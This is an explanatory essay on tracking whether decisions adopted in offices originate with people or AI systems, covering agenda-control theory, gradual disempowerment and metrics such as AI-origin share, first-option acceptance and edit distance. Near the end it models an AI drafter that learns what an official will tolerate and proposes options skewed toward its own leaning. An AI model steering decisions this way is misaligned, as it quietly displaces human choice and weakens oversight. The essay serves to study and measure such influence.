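# Tracking Whether Adopted Options Come from People or from AI

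## Why it matters who drafts the options

Tracking where adopted options come from means recording who or what first proposed the course of action an organization took, which alternatives were presented with it, and how much the person who approved it changed it. This matters most where an AI system writes the proposals and a person picks one. It bears on an old question in political science, who controls the agenda, and a newer one in AI safety, whether people keep real influence over decisions that are formally theirs. An option is a course of action or a text that could become the decision. The option set is all the options that reach the person or body that decides, and the adopted option is the one that becomes the final decision, even if it is edited first.

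Suppose the head of a city's permit office, where building applications have piled up for months, asks an AI system for four ways to cut the backlog. It suggests letting licensed contractors certify their own small jobs, hiring temporary reviewers, charging extra for fast-track review, or adding an online form that rejects incomplete applications before they enter the queue. She picks self-certification, changes two sentences in the draft memo and signs it.

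The city's file now holds a memo, a date and her signature. Anyone who reads it later will correctly conclude that she made the decision, but they won't learn that an AI system came up with all four options, or that self-certification was at the top of the list. They also won't learn that the city could have stopped requiring permits for small jobs or borrowed reviewers from the neighboring county, options she might have preferred but that weren't on the list.

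The signed memo doesn't show how the official came to choose self-certification. She may have wanted it for years, known the arguments for and against, and used the AI system to save herself an afternoon of typing. Or she may never have heard of it before that morning, read the first item, found it sensible and moved on to her next meeting.

Real city halls already produce files like this one. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) reports on thousands of pages of chatbot logs that two newsrooms obtained from Washington state cities through public records requests. Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, sent a member of Congress a letter urging him to co-sponsor a bill that would make it easier for cities to buy police drones. ChatGPT wrote the whole letter from a three-sentence prompt by a member of her administration. Everett's city council also approved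 updates to the comprehensive plan, which guides the city's future development, and those updates included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text. State guidance calls for labels on AI-generated government documents, but none of the records Sanford reviewed had one.

The origin of these texts became known only because the logs survived and reporters asked for them. Asking the signer would not have been a good substitute, because Franklin could not remember whether her staff had told her where the drone letter came from. Logs also have gaps: Kim Lund, the mayor of Bellingham, had used chatbots without logging in, so there were no records of her own chats to release.

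### Power over what people get to choose from

Political scientists and sociologists argued about a version of this problem around 1960, when they disagreed about who ran American cities. Sociologists kept finding a small elite in charge, while political scientists kept finding that power was widely spread, and much of the difference came from their methods. The political scientists looked at specific decisions and asked who got their way. Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), included a rough test of influence, close to a tally of how often a person successfully starts a policy, with or without opposition, or vetoes one that others started.

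In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) replied that this kind of research covers only one face of power, in which A openly takes part in a decision and prevails over B. A can also act earlier, by maintaining values and procedural rules that keep certain issues from being raised publicly. If A succeeds, researchers have no decision on the issue to study. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they named this practice nondecision-making and described it as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues.

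Drafting the options is a form of agenda control, which is power over outcomes that comes from deciding which options people consider, in what order and with what default. A committee clerk who writes the shortlist has some of this power even if she has no vote.

The permit case is milder than the suppression of issues that Bachrach and Baratz had in mind, because the official raised the issue herself and the AI system determined only which answers she saw. But choosing the answers can also keep an issue from coming up, because a list of answers reflects a view of the problem. An AI system that treats a backlog as a shortage of reviewers will offer ways to get more reviewers, and the official may never consider whether the city requires too many permits. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) places the start of AI's authority at about this point, well before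 any final decision, where need turns into a predicted cost, merit into a score and risk into a probability. An adviser can also gain influence without narrowing the list. Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formal model of an AI system that can only talk, in which a person's reliance on the advice grows with use.

The older theory needs some care when applied to software. Under Bachrach and Baratz's strict 1963 definition, A has power over B only if the two disagree and B gives way for fear of losing something. An AI system that lists four options threatens nobody, and the official may agree with every word. Its effect on her is closer to what they call influence, so "power" has a looser meaning in agenda control than in their definition. They did not require a deliberate plan, though. A footnote to *Two Faces of Power* describes people who dominate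 a city without being aware of it, because nobody has seriously challenged their position. By the same reasoning, one can ask, without assuming that an AI system wants anything, whether its lists steer the permit office.

They also warned against inferring power from a success rate, which applies directly to any attempt at measurement. A president who sends Congress only bills that most members will like may see every one of them pass, but this doesn't show that he has power over Congress. Similarly, an AI system might fit its suggestions to an official's known tastes. She would then adopt nearly everything it drafts, and the high rate would reflect her influence on the drafts at least as much as their influence on her. It can also be a mistake to infer a lack of power from a lack of vetoes. In New Haven, a citizens' commission never vetoed the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as good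 evidence that it had little power. Bachrach and Baratz thought it just as plausible that the mayor never proposed anything the commission would want to fight.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that nobody had turned the "nondecision" into a workable tool of analysis, and that ordinary research on decisions could do the same work. The objection is strong for options that nobody ever wrote down, such as dropping the permit requirement in the case above. It is weaker when an AI system wrote the options down, because a researcher can compare the ordered, time-stamped log with what the organization finally did. People who set an agenda in informal conversation rarely leave such a detailed record.

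### Four roles inside one decision

A decision involves at least four jobs, which different parties can do: raising the issue, drafting the options, choosing one, and editing the chosen text before it becomes final. In the permit office, the official did all of these except draft the options. Her signature shows only that she made the choice, but most readers of the file will credit her with all four jobs.

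Public policy scholars divide human actors in a similar way. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, objected to treating everyone who works on a policy field as one community. They distinguished the experts who articulate a problem, the enthusiasts for particular policy tools who devise the alternatives, and the coalitions that compete to get their preferred alternative adopted. In climate policy, for instance, the group that defines the problem works independently of the group that favours emissions trading. The same people can belong to more than one group, and Mukherjee and Howlett think the amount of overlap has to be established case by case. Their scheme has no separate category for editing, but one is needed when drafts arrive as finished prose, because a person who rewrites a draft heavily enough has taken it over, though changing two sentences probably isn't enough.

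In the Washington logs, the division of labour between staff and ChatGPT varies widely even within one city government. For the drone letter, Everett's staff supplied the purpose and ChatGPT wrote the text, which was sent word for word. Another staffer uploaded an existing draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked ChatGPT which policy questions the city should consider, so the chatbot helped raise the issues. For a Sound Transit meeting, a staffer asked ChatGPT for a speech, but Sanford found from the video that the mayor's speech was only vaguely similar to ChatGPT's version. A citizen would learn very little about any of these cases from the label "written with the help of AI", because it would apply to all of them.

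Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions have started to draw similar distinctions. *Who Does What?* (2026) sorts the uses of language models in decision-making into 17 roles and places them on a scale of human versus AI control. A model that only processes data for people to deliberate over is toward the human end. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026), a framework for research on educational software, separates formal authority, meaning who may choose, veto or override, from how the system arranges the options through defaults, constraints and prominence. A signature does not show this difference. If a tutoring program shows hints by default after repeated errors, that default shifts effective control by steering the student toward accepting the help, even where the student is free to refuse it. The permit official was similarly free to reject all four options or write a fifth.

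### What a count of signatures misses

People want to measure where adopted options come from largely because they worry about slow change. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden leap in AI capability or a machine rebellion. As AI takes over more labour and thinking, institutions that used to depend on people depend on them less. The group first circulated this argument in January 2025. They called for research to estimate how far disempowerment has gone and proposed metrics of human influence over economic and political decisions.

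The suggestions concerned whole economies and political systems, and they included no procedure for scoring one decision in one office. The research priorities were similarly broad: distinguishing AI that augments people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, finding the thresholds past which human influence is badly compromised, and measuring whether interventions work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) restated these priorities more than a year later and said that, even for military systems alone, researchers still needed a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It suggested that methods like time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies might eventually detect the process early. To build a time series, however, someone must first choose a quantity to measure.

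The share of decisions that a human signs is an obvious measure and easy to collect, but it doesn't show whether AI is augmenting people or displacing them, which is the question Kulveit and colleagues put first. In one history of the permit memo, AI saved the official an afternoon of typing, which is augmentation. In the other, the official had never heard of self-certification, which looks more like displacement. Both histories add one human signature to the count. The problem gets worse over time. Suppose a city's staff go from writing every option themselves to writing none over five years. If the rules require a human signature, the share of signed decisions stays at 100 percent.

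A person who reads a text, agrees with it and answers for it seems to be responsible for it, wherever it came from, but that doesn't settle who shaped the decision. Lund told Sanford that she reads AI drafts from top to bottom, changes a word or two, and feels that the text is her own "when I put my name on it". Mayors were signing letters written by their assistants long before 2022. The argument that signing makes a text the signer's own gets weaker as reading gets more hurried. It also assumes that the signer would have noticed a missing option, which is hard when the list looks complete.

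Three indicators try to get at what the signature leaves out:

- The AI-origin share is the share of final decisions whose adopted option first appeared in an AI system's output.
- The first-option acceptance rate is the share of decisions in which people adopt the option presented first.
- Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the adopted text.

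The permit memo would raise the AI-origin share and the first-option acceptance rate, and its edit distance would be small. Each indicator is simple to calculate once an organization has defined what counts as one decision, but none of them measures which options were never drafted.

No organization appears to have published these figures for all of its decisions, so most of the evidence comes from close analogues and single deployments. Researchers use formal models of agenda-setting to work out what a proposer can gain from writing the list or setting the default. Scholars of parliaments trace passages of law back to earlier documents, usually written by people. Workplace data give some evidence of how much of an AI draft professionals keep and how often staff overrule a system's recommendation. In experiments, researchers vary the order and quality of the options and test whether people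 remember which ideas were theirs. Audits of conversation logs, like the one in Washington, are most like the permit office case because auditors can compare the draft with the signed text.

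## The three indicators and how to calculate them

A hypothetical office makes 200 decisions in a year. Before 150 of them, an AI system gives the director a list of four options. In 90 of those cases, she adopts an option that first appeared in the AI system's output, and 75 of those 90 options were at the top of their lists. In the other 60 cases, she reads the list and decides on something else. Nobody consults an AI system for the remaining 50 decisions. These counts are enough to calculate two of the indicators, but the third, edit distance, also requires the texts.

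### Counting decisions

AI-origin share = decisions whose adopted option first appeared in AI output ÷ all final decisions

For this office the share is 90 ÷ 200, or 45 percent. Each decision counts once, so a new parking sign has the same weight as a ten-year contract.

Dividing by the 150 decisions that came with a list gives 60 percent instead. The 45 percent is the share of all the office's decisions that began with AI, while the 60 percent is how often the director adopted an AI option when she had one. The two figures can move in opposite directions. If she asked for lists before all 200 decisions next year and adopted 100 AI options, the share of all decisions would rise from 45 to 50 percent, and the share of decisions with a list would fall from 60 to 50 percent. Someone who published only one of these could truthfully report that AI's role had grown or that it had shrunk, depending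 on which figure they chose.

First-option acceptance rate = decisions that adopted the option presented first ÷ decisions that came with an ordered list

The director adopted the top option from 75 of the 150 lists, or 50 percent, which means little without a benchmark. If the four options in each list were in random order and order had no effect, each position would get a quarter of the 90 adoptions. Chance would therefore put 22.5 adopted options in first place, which is 15 percent of the 150 lists. This benchmark is below 25 percent because the director adopted nothing from 60 of the lists. An analyst can instead leave out those 60 lists and compare 75 ÷ 90, or 83 percent, with 25 percent. Either way, she adopted the top option more than three times as often as chance predicts. The 25 percent applies only to lists of four options (it would be 50 percent for two and 10 percent for ten),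 so where lengths vary the analyst has to work out the benchmark list by list.

A rate above the benchmark doesn't show that position caused the choice. Experiments have found that order can change what people pick, but an AI system may also put the best option first, in which case the director is right to keep choosing it. To separate these explanations, the office would have to shuffle the lists before she sees them.

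### Edit distance, word by word

Edit distance applies only to the 90 decisions that have both an AI draft and an adopted text. It gives one number per text, so an office should report the spread of those numbers as well as their average. It also leaves out the 60 lists that the director turned down, so an office could have a tiny average edit distance while rejecting 40 percent of the lists it receives.

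The standard version is Levenshtein distance, introduced in 1965. To compare the draft "The permit is granted" with the adopted text "The permit is not granted", a computer fills in a table. Each cell holds the fewest edits needed to turn the first few words of the draft into the first few words of the adopted text.

| Draft (down) / adopted text (across) | nothing | The | permit | is | not | granted |
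|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| The | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| permit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| is | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| granted | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top row is easy, because getting from nothing to three words takes three insertions. The left column works the same way with deletions. Every other cell is the smallest of three numbers:

- the cell above plus one, for deleting a word of the draft
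- the cell to the left plus one, for inserting a word
- the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus one if the two words differ (a substitution) and plus nothing if they match.

The distance is in the bottom right corner. "The permit is" and "granted" already match, and inserting "not" is one edit, so the distance is 1.

That one edit reverses the decision. If the official instead rewrites the draft as "We have approved your application", the distance is 5 (four substitutions and an insertion) because the two sentences share no words, but the applicant still gets the permit. Edit distance measures how much the wording changed, so it is not a reliable sign of whether the decision changed.

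Raw edit counts also can't be compared across texts of different lengths. Five edits amount to a complete rewrite of a short sentence but only light proofreading of a 2,000-word memo, so analysts usually normalize the count by dividing it by length. They have to say which text's length they used, because adding "not" scores 25 percent when divided by the draft's four words and 20 percent when divided by the adopted text's five. The paraphrase scores 125 percent by the first method, so that score can't be read as a share. Dividing by the number of words in the longer text keeps the score at or below 100 percent, because the distance can never exceed that number. The score also depends on the unit. Counted in characters, "not" and its space are 4 edits in a 25-character sentence, or 16 percent.

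*A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) adapted the measure to handle moved text, which also occurs in offices when people move whole passages around. It divides the number of word edits by the average length of the reference translations, and it counts moving a phrase of any length, over any distance, as one edit. In its example, a machine translation about a Saudi denial needs four edits to match the reference: moving "this week", substituting two words to change "the Saudis" to "Saudi Arabia", and adding the missing word "American". Four edits over 13 words is 31 percent. Plain Levenshtein distance needs six edits for the same pair, or 46 percent. The gap can be much bigger in a memo, where moving a 50-word paragraph counts as one edit under this rule and up to 100 without it.

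Snover and colleagues also found that the edit rate depends heavily on the text used for comparison. It averaged 49.6 percent against translations that people had written independently, but 33.5 percent against a version that annotators had made by correcting the machine's own output. Two people who write up the same decision separately will choose different words, so an office that compares an AI draft with a memo somebody wrote from scratch will mostly measure ordinary variation in style.

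Edit distance gives some information about human effort. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 between Levenshtein distance and the time people spent editing. A compression-based measure, which handles moved blocks of text better, reached 0.81 when the comparison included the expert material that went into the edits. But *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) points out that small changes can take a lot of judgment and large ones can be mechanical. For example, an official might spend a day deciding whether to insert "not".

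### Word overlap and similarity of meaning

Studies of AI drafts often use two other families of scores. Overlap scores count the runs of words (called n-grams, where n is the length of the run) that two texts share. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a set of these scores for grading machine summaries against human ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines ROUGE-N as the share of the reference text's n-grams that also occur in the candidate text. ROUGE-L takes the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference. BLEU, which comes from translation, starts instead from the share of the candidate's n-grams that occur in the reference. *Not All Is Lost* (2026) gives the usual version, BLEU-4, which combines the shares for runs of one to four words with equal weight and lowers the score of candidates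 that are too short.

To apply these scores to decisions, one can treat the adopted text as the reference and the AI draft as the candidate. The permit sentence then gives these results:

| Measure | Adding "not" | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 1 | 5 |
| Edits ÷ words in the longer text | 20% | 100% |
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 80% | 0% |
| ROUGE-L | 80% | 0% |
| BLEU-4 | 0% | 0% |

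BLEU-4 is zero even for the small edit. The draft contains only one run of four words, "not" interrupts it, and having no matches at any one length makes the whole score zero. This is a quirk of very short texts. By all the other measures, the sentence refusing the permit is far closer to the draft than the sentence granting it.

Scores for similarity of meaning should fix this, at least in principle. An embedding model converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists is their similarity score, with a maximum of 1. Paraphrases do get high scores, but many models barely lower the score when a sentence is negated. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used nine embedding models to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. The paraphrase scored between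 0.82 and 0.95, and the negation between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight models scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. Cao's larger test had more mixed results. For sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the matching sentence scored higher than the negation about 77 percent of the time.

Similarity scores can also miss negation in official and medical texts. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence announcing that grant money may be available has a similarity score of 0.96 with a version containing two extra words and 0.98 with a negated version. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) applied BERTScore, which matches texts word by word using embeddings, to reports on spine scans. The score fell by 6.6 percent both for a paraphrase and for a negation that reversed the finding.

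The closest test to the permit case is *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026), which made 373 small edits to Quebec's road safety and car insurance statutes. Each edit changes the legal force of a sentence, for instance by replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), but leaves about 93 percent of the words unchanged. For each metric, Baral took the range between its score for two identical sentences and its score for two unrelated ones, then calculated how far across that range the edit moved the score. Scores from seven embedding and BERTScore metrics moved only 2 to 4 percent of the range. Scores from a language model that graded the sentences against a legal rubric moved 37 percent, but it still gave the altered clauses 6.7 points out of ten on average. An entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, did best at 67 percent when run in both directions. Even that result may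 overstate how well the model works, because the training data for entailment models contain many contrasts of this kind, and Baral didn't check how the model handles harmless paraphrases.

Combining several measures doesn't help much either. The similarity score that Do and colleagues use for text is 50 percent Levenshtein, 40 percent meaning and 10 percent style. Adding "not" leaves the Levenshtein part high and usually the meaning part too, so the combined score will also be high. Better models may detect such changes more reliably, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that extra training on synthetic examples makes embeddings more sensitive to negation. For now, an office that publishes edit distances should record separately whether the edits changed what it decided. With 90 texts a year, somebody can check this by reading both versions.

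### How much of the draft survived, and how much of the result it makes up

Retention = parts of the draft that survive in the adopted text ÷ all parts of the draft

Draft-derived share = parts of the adopted text that came from the draft ÷ all parts of the adopted text

Retention is the share of the draft that survives, and the draft-derived share is the share of the adopted text that came from the draft. Both can be counted in words or sentences. They can differ greatly for the same pair of texts, though people often confuse them. Suppose an AI draft has 100 words, and an official keeps 90 of them and adds 410 of her own. Retention is 90 percent (90 ÷ 100), but the draft-derived share is 18 percent (90 ÷ 500). If each surviving word counts once in each text, the draft-derived share divided by retention equals the length of the draft divided by the length of the adopted text.

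A single deployment at Google DeepMind and several climate research institutes produced almost this pattern. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists wrote a report on the stability of a system of Atlantic currents, starting from a draft by a Gemini-based assistant. Of the draft's 131 sentences, 123 (93.9 percent) had a counterpart in the final report, but only 120 of the final report's 288 sentences (41.7 percent) had a counterpart in the draft. A salesperson could accurately say that leading experts kept 94 percent of what the AI wrote, and a skeptic could just as accurately say that they contributed most of the report themselves.

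The two numerators, 123 and 120, differ because the scientists merged some sentences and split others, so Buck and colleagues let one sentence match several and counted a match whenever two sentences expressed the same theme. This standard is generous, because a sentence can count as retained even if the experts changed its conclusion. One of the two most consequential corrections in the report changed a single word, from "Medium" to "Low", in the stated confidence that human activity is weakening the currents.

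The gap can also run the other way. Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026), in *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, studied a company that uses an AI system to draft bids for public contracts in Australia and New Zealand. In one bid, after a human editor worked from the draft, only 7.9 percent of the system's text survived, but that text made up 20.5 percent of the submitted answers. By the length rule above, the draft must have been about two and a half times as long as the answers that replaced it. Before counting, Yu and colleagues had to exclude the customer's questions and instructions, because 26 percent of the ten-word runs in the finished document were already in the blank form. An office that works with templates would need to do the same.

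Buck and colleagues' 93.9 percent comes from matching themes, whereas Yu and colleagues' 7.9 percent comes from matching wording, so the two figures don't show that climate scientists trust AI twelve times as much as bid writers do. The matching rule can change the result even within one study, which is why *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) measures the draft-derived share twice, once with nearly verbatim runs of words and once with embeddings that also pick up paraphrases.

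### What a keystroke log adds

All of these measures compare texts at two points in time and leave out what happened in between. Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *NIRVANA*, also recorded the writing process. They asked 77 US college students to use an online editor with ChatGPT built in to write an essay about automation, and they logged every keystroke and query and all pasted text. The task is only an analogue for organizational decisions, the essays didn't count toward a grade, and the model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

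The two ratios use four word counts: words the student added (HA), the student's own words that they deleted (HD), words pasted from ChatGPT (GP), and pasted words the student later deleted (GD).

Human Contribution Ratio = (HA − HD) ÷ [(HA − HD) + (GP − GD)]

Human Edit Ratio = (HA + HD + GD) ÷ (HA + HD + GP + GD)

The Human Contribution Ratio is the share of the final essay that the student typed, roughly the reverse of the draft-derived share. It misses the work of students who write a whole essay and then ask ChatGPT to polish it, so Jelson and colleagues also use the Human Edit Ratio. If a student types 300 words, deletes them and pastes in a 320-word revision, her Human Contribution Ratio is 0 ÷ 320, or zero, the same as for a student who only pasted 320 words from ChatGPT. The Human Edit Ratio adds the number of words typed to the number deleted, then divides by that sum plus the number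 pasted. For the first student it is (300 + 300) ÷ (300 + 300 + 320), or 65 percent, and for the second it is zero.

Most of the essays were almost entirely the student's own words or almost entirely ChatGPT's. Jelson and colleagues sorted the writers into four groups:

| Group | Students | Average Human Contribution Ratio | Average Human Edit Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead Authors | 37 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
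| Collaborators | 15 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Vibe Writers | 14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Drafters | 11 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

Weighting the groups by size gives an average human contribution of about 59 percent, which is close to the actual figure for the 15 Collaborators but far off for nearly everyone else. If workplace drafts split the same way, an office that reports only its average edit distance will be reporting a figure that matches very few of its drafts.

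Jelson and colleagues acknowledge that neither ratio captures where the ideas came from. One of the Lead Authors pasted the assignment into ChatGPT, took ideas from the answer and then wrote the essay alone, so some of the ideas in the human-written text came from AI. One of the Collaborators started from a ChatGPT essay, kept the position ChatGPT had chosen from the three on offer, and made small changes to the style. This is the main reason to keep the AI-origin share separate from edit distance. An official who picks an option from an AI list and writes the memo in her own words has adopted an AI-origin option, even though the edit distance is close to the maximum.

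### Choices that change the result

Two analysts with the same complete log could still report very different AI-origin shares because the definition leaves several things open, most basically what counts as one decision. The example office has 200 decisions and a share of 45 percent. If it also approves 800 routine applications a year without AI, counting those lowers the share to 90 ÷ 1,000, or 9 percent. Splitting AI-origin decisions raises the share. Suppose 10 of the 90 AI-origin decisions were packages of five measures that the office could have adopted separately. Counting each measure adds 40 decisions to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and the share becomes 130 ÷ 240, or 54 percent. No unit is uniquely correct, but counting each entry in the office's records as one decision is workable if the filing system stays the same throughout the series.

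Merged options are harder to classify. The director might combine the first and third items on a list, or attach a colleague's idea to an AI proposal. If 20 of the 90 adopted options were half AI and half human, the AI-origin share is 45 percent if any AI element counts, 35 percent if only pure AI options count, and 40 percent if each mixed option counts as one half. The first-option rate also needs a rule for merged options, since a director who merges the first and third items has, in a sense, adopted the first.

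Do and colleagues built fractional credit into a platform where volunteers edit AI-written audio descriptions of videos for blind viewers. Each time a new editor revises a description, the system multiplies each earlier contributor's share by the fraction of the previous version that survived. If the AI's share is 60 percent and the next editor keeps half, it falls to 30 percent. This method handles long chains of editors well, but it has all the problems of the similarity score it uses, so an editor who reverses a description's meaning by changing one word will get very little credit.

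An option that the person put in the prompt counts as the person's, because the AI-origin share depends on where an option *first* appeared. If the permit official typed "give me four options, including self-certification", self-certification was her idea, even if the AI wrote the paragraph about it. If 30 of the 90 options in the example were already in the prompts, the AI-origin share falls from 45 to 30 percent. When a prompt contains only a vague hint, a reasonable rule is to credit the person only if a reader could have named the course of action from the prompt alone.

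Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) show in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* that a score for human contribution can depend heavily on which prompt is on record. The score they tested estimates human contribution from how much the prompt helps a language model predict the text. If a text's total "surprise" is 100 units without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 60 percent human. They asked models to write news articles from a title and to include eight random identification codes, which add nothing to the story. They then scored the same articles with the full prompt and again with the codes left out of the prompt. For one model, the average score fell from 85 percent human to 15 percent.

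The record doesn't show who wrote the prompt, and a better score wouldn't fix that. A person may have thought of the options herself or pasted them in from an earlier conversation with another chatbot. Amin and colleagues prove that any method that uses only the transcript must, in the worst case, be wrong by at least half of the contribution in dispute. If the true human share is either 80 percent or zero and the transcript fits both, the safest guess is 40 percent, which is off by 40 points either way. This limits certainty about individual cases, but average estimates could still be fairly accurate in an office whose habits are well known. Settling a particular case requires tracing the option back through earlier chats, emails and files.

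Tracing an option back to its source can also take credit away from the AI system. The bid-writing system that Yu and colleagues describe gives its drafting model the closest matching answer from the company's past bids, if there is one. A sentence that seems to come from the AI may therefore be one a colleague wrote years ago, and an analyst who searches only the chat log will miss this. Whoever calculates the share should say how far back they looked.

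Finally, there is the parking sign that counts as much as the ten-year contract. An analyst can weight each decision by its stakes:

Weighted AI-origin share = total weight of the AI-origin decisions ÷ total weight of all decisions

Suppose 10 of the office's 200 decisions involve $1 million each and the other 190 involve $10,000 each, for a total of $11.9 million. If people came up with the options in all ten large cases, the AI-origin decisions are worth $0.9 million and the weighted share is about 8 percent. If the options in all ten came from AI lists, the AI-origin decisions are worth $10.8 million and the weighted share is about 91 percent. The unweighted share is 45 percent in both cases.

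People may keep the expensive decisions for themselves. In the bid that Yu and colleagues examined, the final pricing answers contained none of the system's text, partly because the system is designed to leave a placeholder for prices instead of making up a number. Even so, an unweighted average gives pricing, which is commercially central to the bid, no more weight than paragraphs about system monitoring. Money is only one possible weight, and a poor one for a decision about tenants' rights or police drones. An office that picks its weights after seeing the results could justify almost any figure between 8 and 91 percent, so it should fix them in advance and publish the unweighted share as well.

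## What theory says these indicators can reveal about power

When an office fixes its definitions in advance and reports an AI-origin share of 45 percent, readers learn where its decisions started, but not how far AI moved them away from what the people in the office wanted. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, with a committee or a bureaucrat in place of the AI system. An analyst can use their models to calculate both the indicators and the drafter's influence. This evidence is theoretical. It shows what can happen under stated assumptions, and almost none of it comes from real offices.

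### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a vote on public spending in which only one body, such as a school board, can propose a budget. Residents can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, they get a fallback budget, which the law sets and the board can't change. The board wants to spend as much as possible and knows exactly what the residents want. Because nobody else can propose a budget, residents can't hold out for the one they would like best.

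The permit office fits the model with small changes. Suppose the rule that lets contractors certify their own small jobs needs a limit on the value of a job. The official thinks the limit should be $5,000, and for her, setting it too high is as bad as setting it too low by the same amount. The AI system tends to propose $10,000. The model treats this figure as the drafter's ideal, though for an AI system it may just be the number its training makes most likely. Assume for now that the official can only accept or reject a draft, and that she accepts if it is exactly as good as the fallback.

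Suppose the official deciding whether to sign the draft wants a self-certification limit of $5,000. If the city has no self-certification today, rejecting the draft leaves the limit at zero, $5,000 below her ideal. A limit of $10,000 is no further from her ideal, so she signs. If an older rule already allows self-certification up to $4,000, rejection leaves the limit only $1,000 from her ideal, and the most she will accept is $6,000. A drafter who also wants a $5,000 limit proposes $5,000.

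| Fallback outcome | Drafter's ideal | Limits she would accept | Limit adopted | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-certification ($0) | $10,000 | $0 to $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| The old $4,000 limit | $10,000 | $4,000 to $6,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Either of these | $5,000 | A range that includes $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

In every row she accepts the draft and changes nothing, so the AI-origin share and the acceptance rate are 100 percent and the edit distance is zero. But the drafter moved the limit by $5,000 in one row and not at all in another. The difference between the first two rows comes entirely from the fallback, which none of the indicators includes. Romer and Rosenthal describe the proposal as a threat and write, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat".

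They also showed that a large majority of residents may be better off if the board can levy some tax without asking them than if it needs approval for every dollar, a result they called seemingly perverse. In the permit example, suppose the AI system could set a limit of up to $4,000 without the official's signature and needed it only to go higher. She would end up with a limit of $6,000. If the system needed her signature for any limit, and refusing meant having no rule, she would end up with $10,000. Requiring more human approvals can therefore leave people with an outcome they like less, at least when refusing would be very bad for them.

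Romer and Rosenthal suggested that Oregon's school districts could provide a test. Each district could spend up to a legal maximum without a vote, so that maximum was the fallback if voters rejected a larger budget. It was based on the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6 percent a year. These fallbacks varied widely and were unrelated to current spending, so researchers could compare the budgets boards got approved under good and bad fallbacks. An office that recorded what would have happened after each rejection could make a similar comparison.

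### The cost of changing a draft

Most officials can edit a draft as well as reject it. Suppose an official's ideal limit is $5,000, and she dislikes making a change as much as she dislikes a limit $1,000 away from that ideal. Typing a new number takes a second, but she may have to send the memo back for legal review or explain the change to a colleague. If the draft sets the limit at $10,000, she will change it to $5,000. If the draft sets it at $6,000, editing would leave her no better off, and she signs it as it is.

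A drafter that anticipates this will propose $6,000 even when the fallback is zero. Her right to edit has helped her a lot by cutting the drafter's gain from $5,000 to $1,000, even though she never used it. The log contains one draft, accepted without changes, just as it would if she had no right to edit.

For a fallback at or below the chooser's ideal and a drafter who wants more than she does, the result is:

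Adopted draft = the smaller of (drafter's ideal) and (chooser's ideal + the smaller of the cost of editing and the distance from her ideal to the fallback)

The outcome therefore depends on the fallback, how hard it is to edit an option, and the gap between the two sets of preferences. The indicators measure only where an option came from and how much its wording changed, so an office would have to find out those three things separately.

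The formula assumes that every edit costs her the same, whatever its size. If larger edits cost more, and correcting a $1,000 error costs her less than living with it, she will correct everything and the drafter gains nothing. Office rules can also raise or lower the cost. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts a workplace where staff can question a system's recommendations before a manager decides with one where the same recommendations become default assignments and employees must justify overriding them. Few people would override a slightly wrong default if they had to write a justification each time.

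In this model, edits appear only when the drafter misjudges the official. If it assumes that editing costs her $3,000, it will propose $8,000, and she will change that to $5,000. That single edit removes the drafter's influence. A high edit rate may therefore mean that the drafter knows her poorly. A falling edit rate is harder to interpret. The system may have learned what she wants and now propose $5,000, or it may have learned what she will tolerate and now propose $6,000. If developers train a system to produce drafts that users accept unchanged, both proposals earn the same reward.

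Researchers can test separately for a gap in preferences. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, had a small Llama model rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model put shareholders first 69 percent of the time and customers first 8 percent. Afterwards, it put shareholders first 28 percent of the time and customers first 42 percent. The model is old, but the experiment shows that an AI drafter can have a consistent leaning and that the vendor's training can change it. An office that switched vendors might get a drafter with different leanings and see no change in its indicators.

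### Lists, second requests and the order of votes

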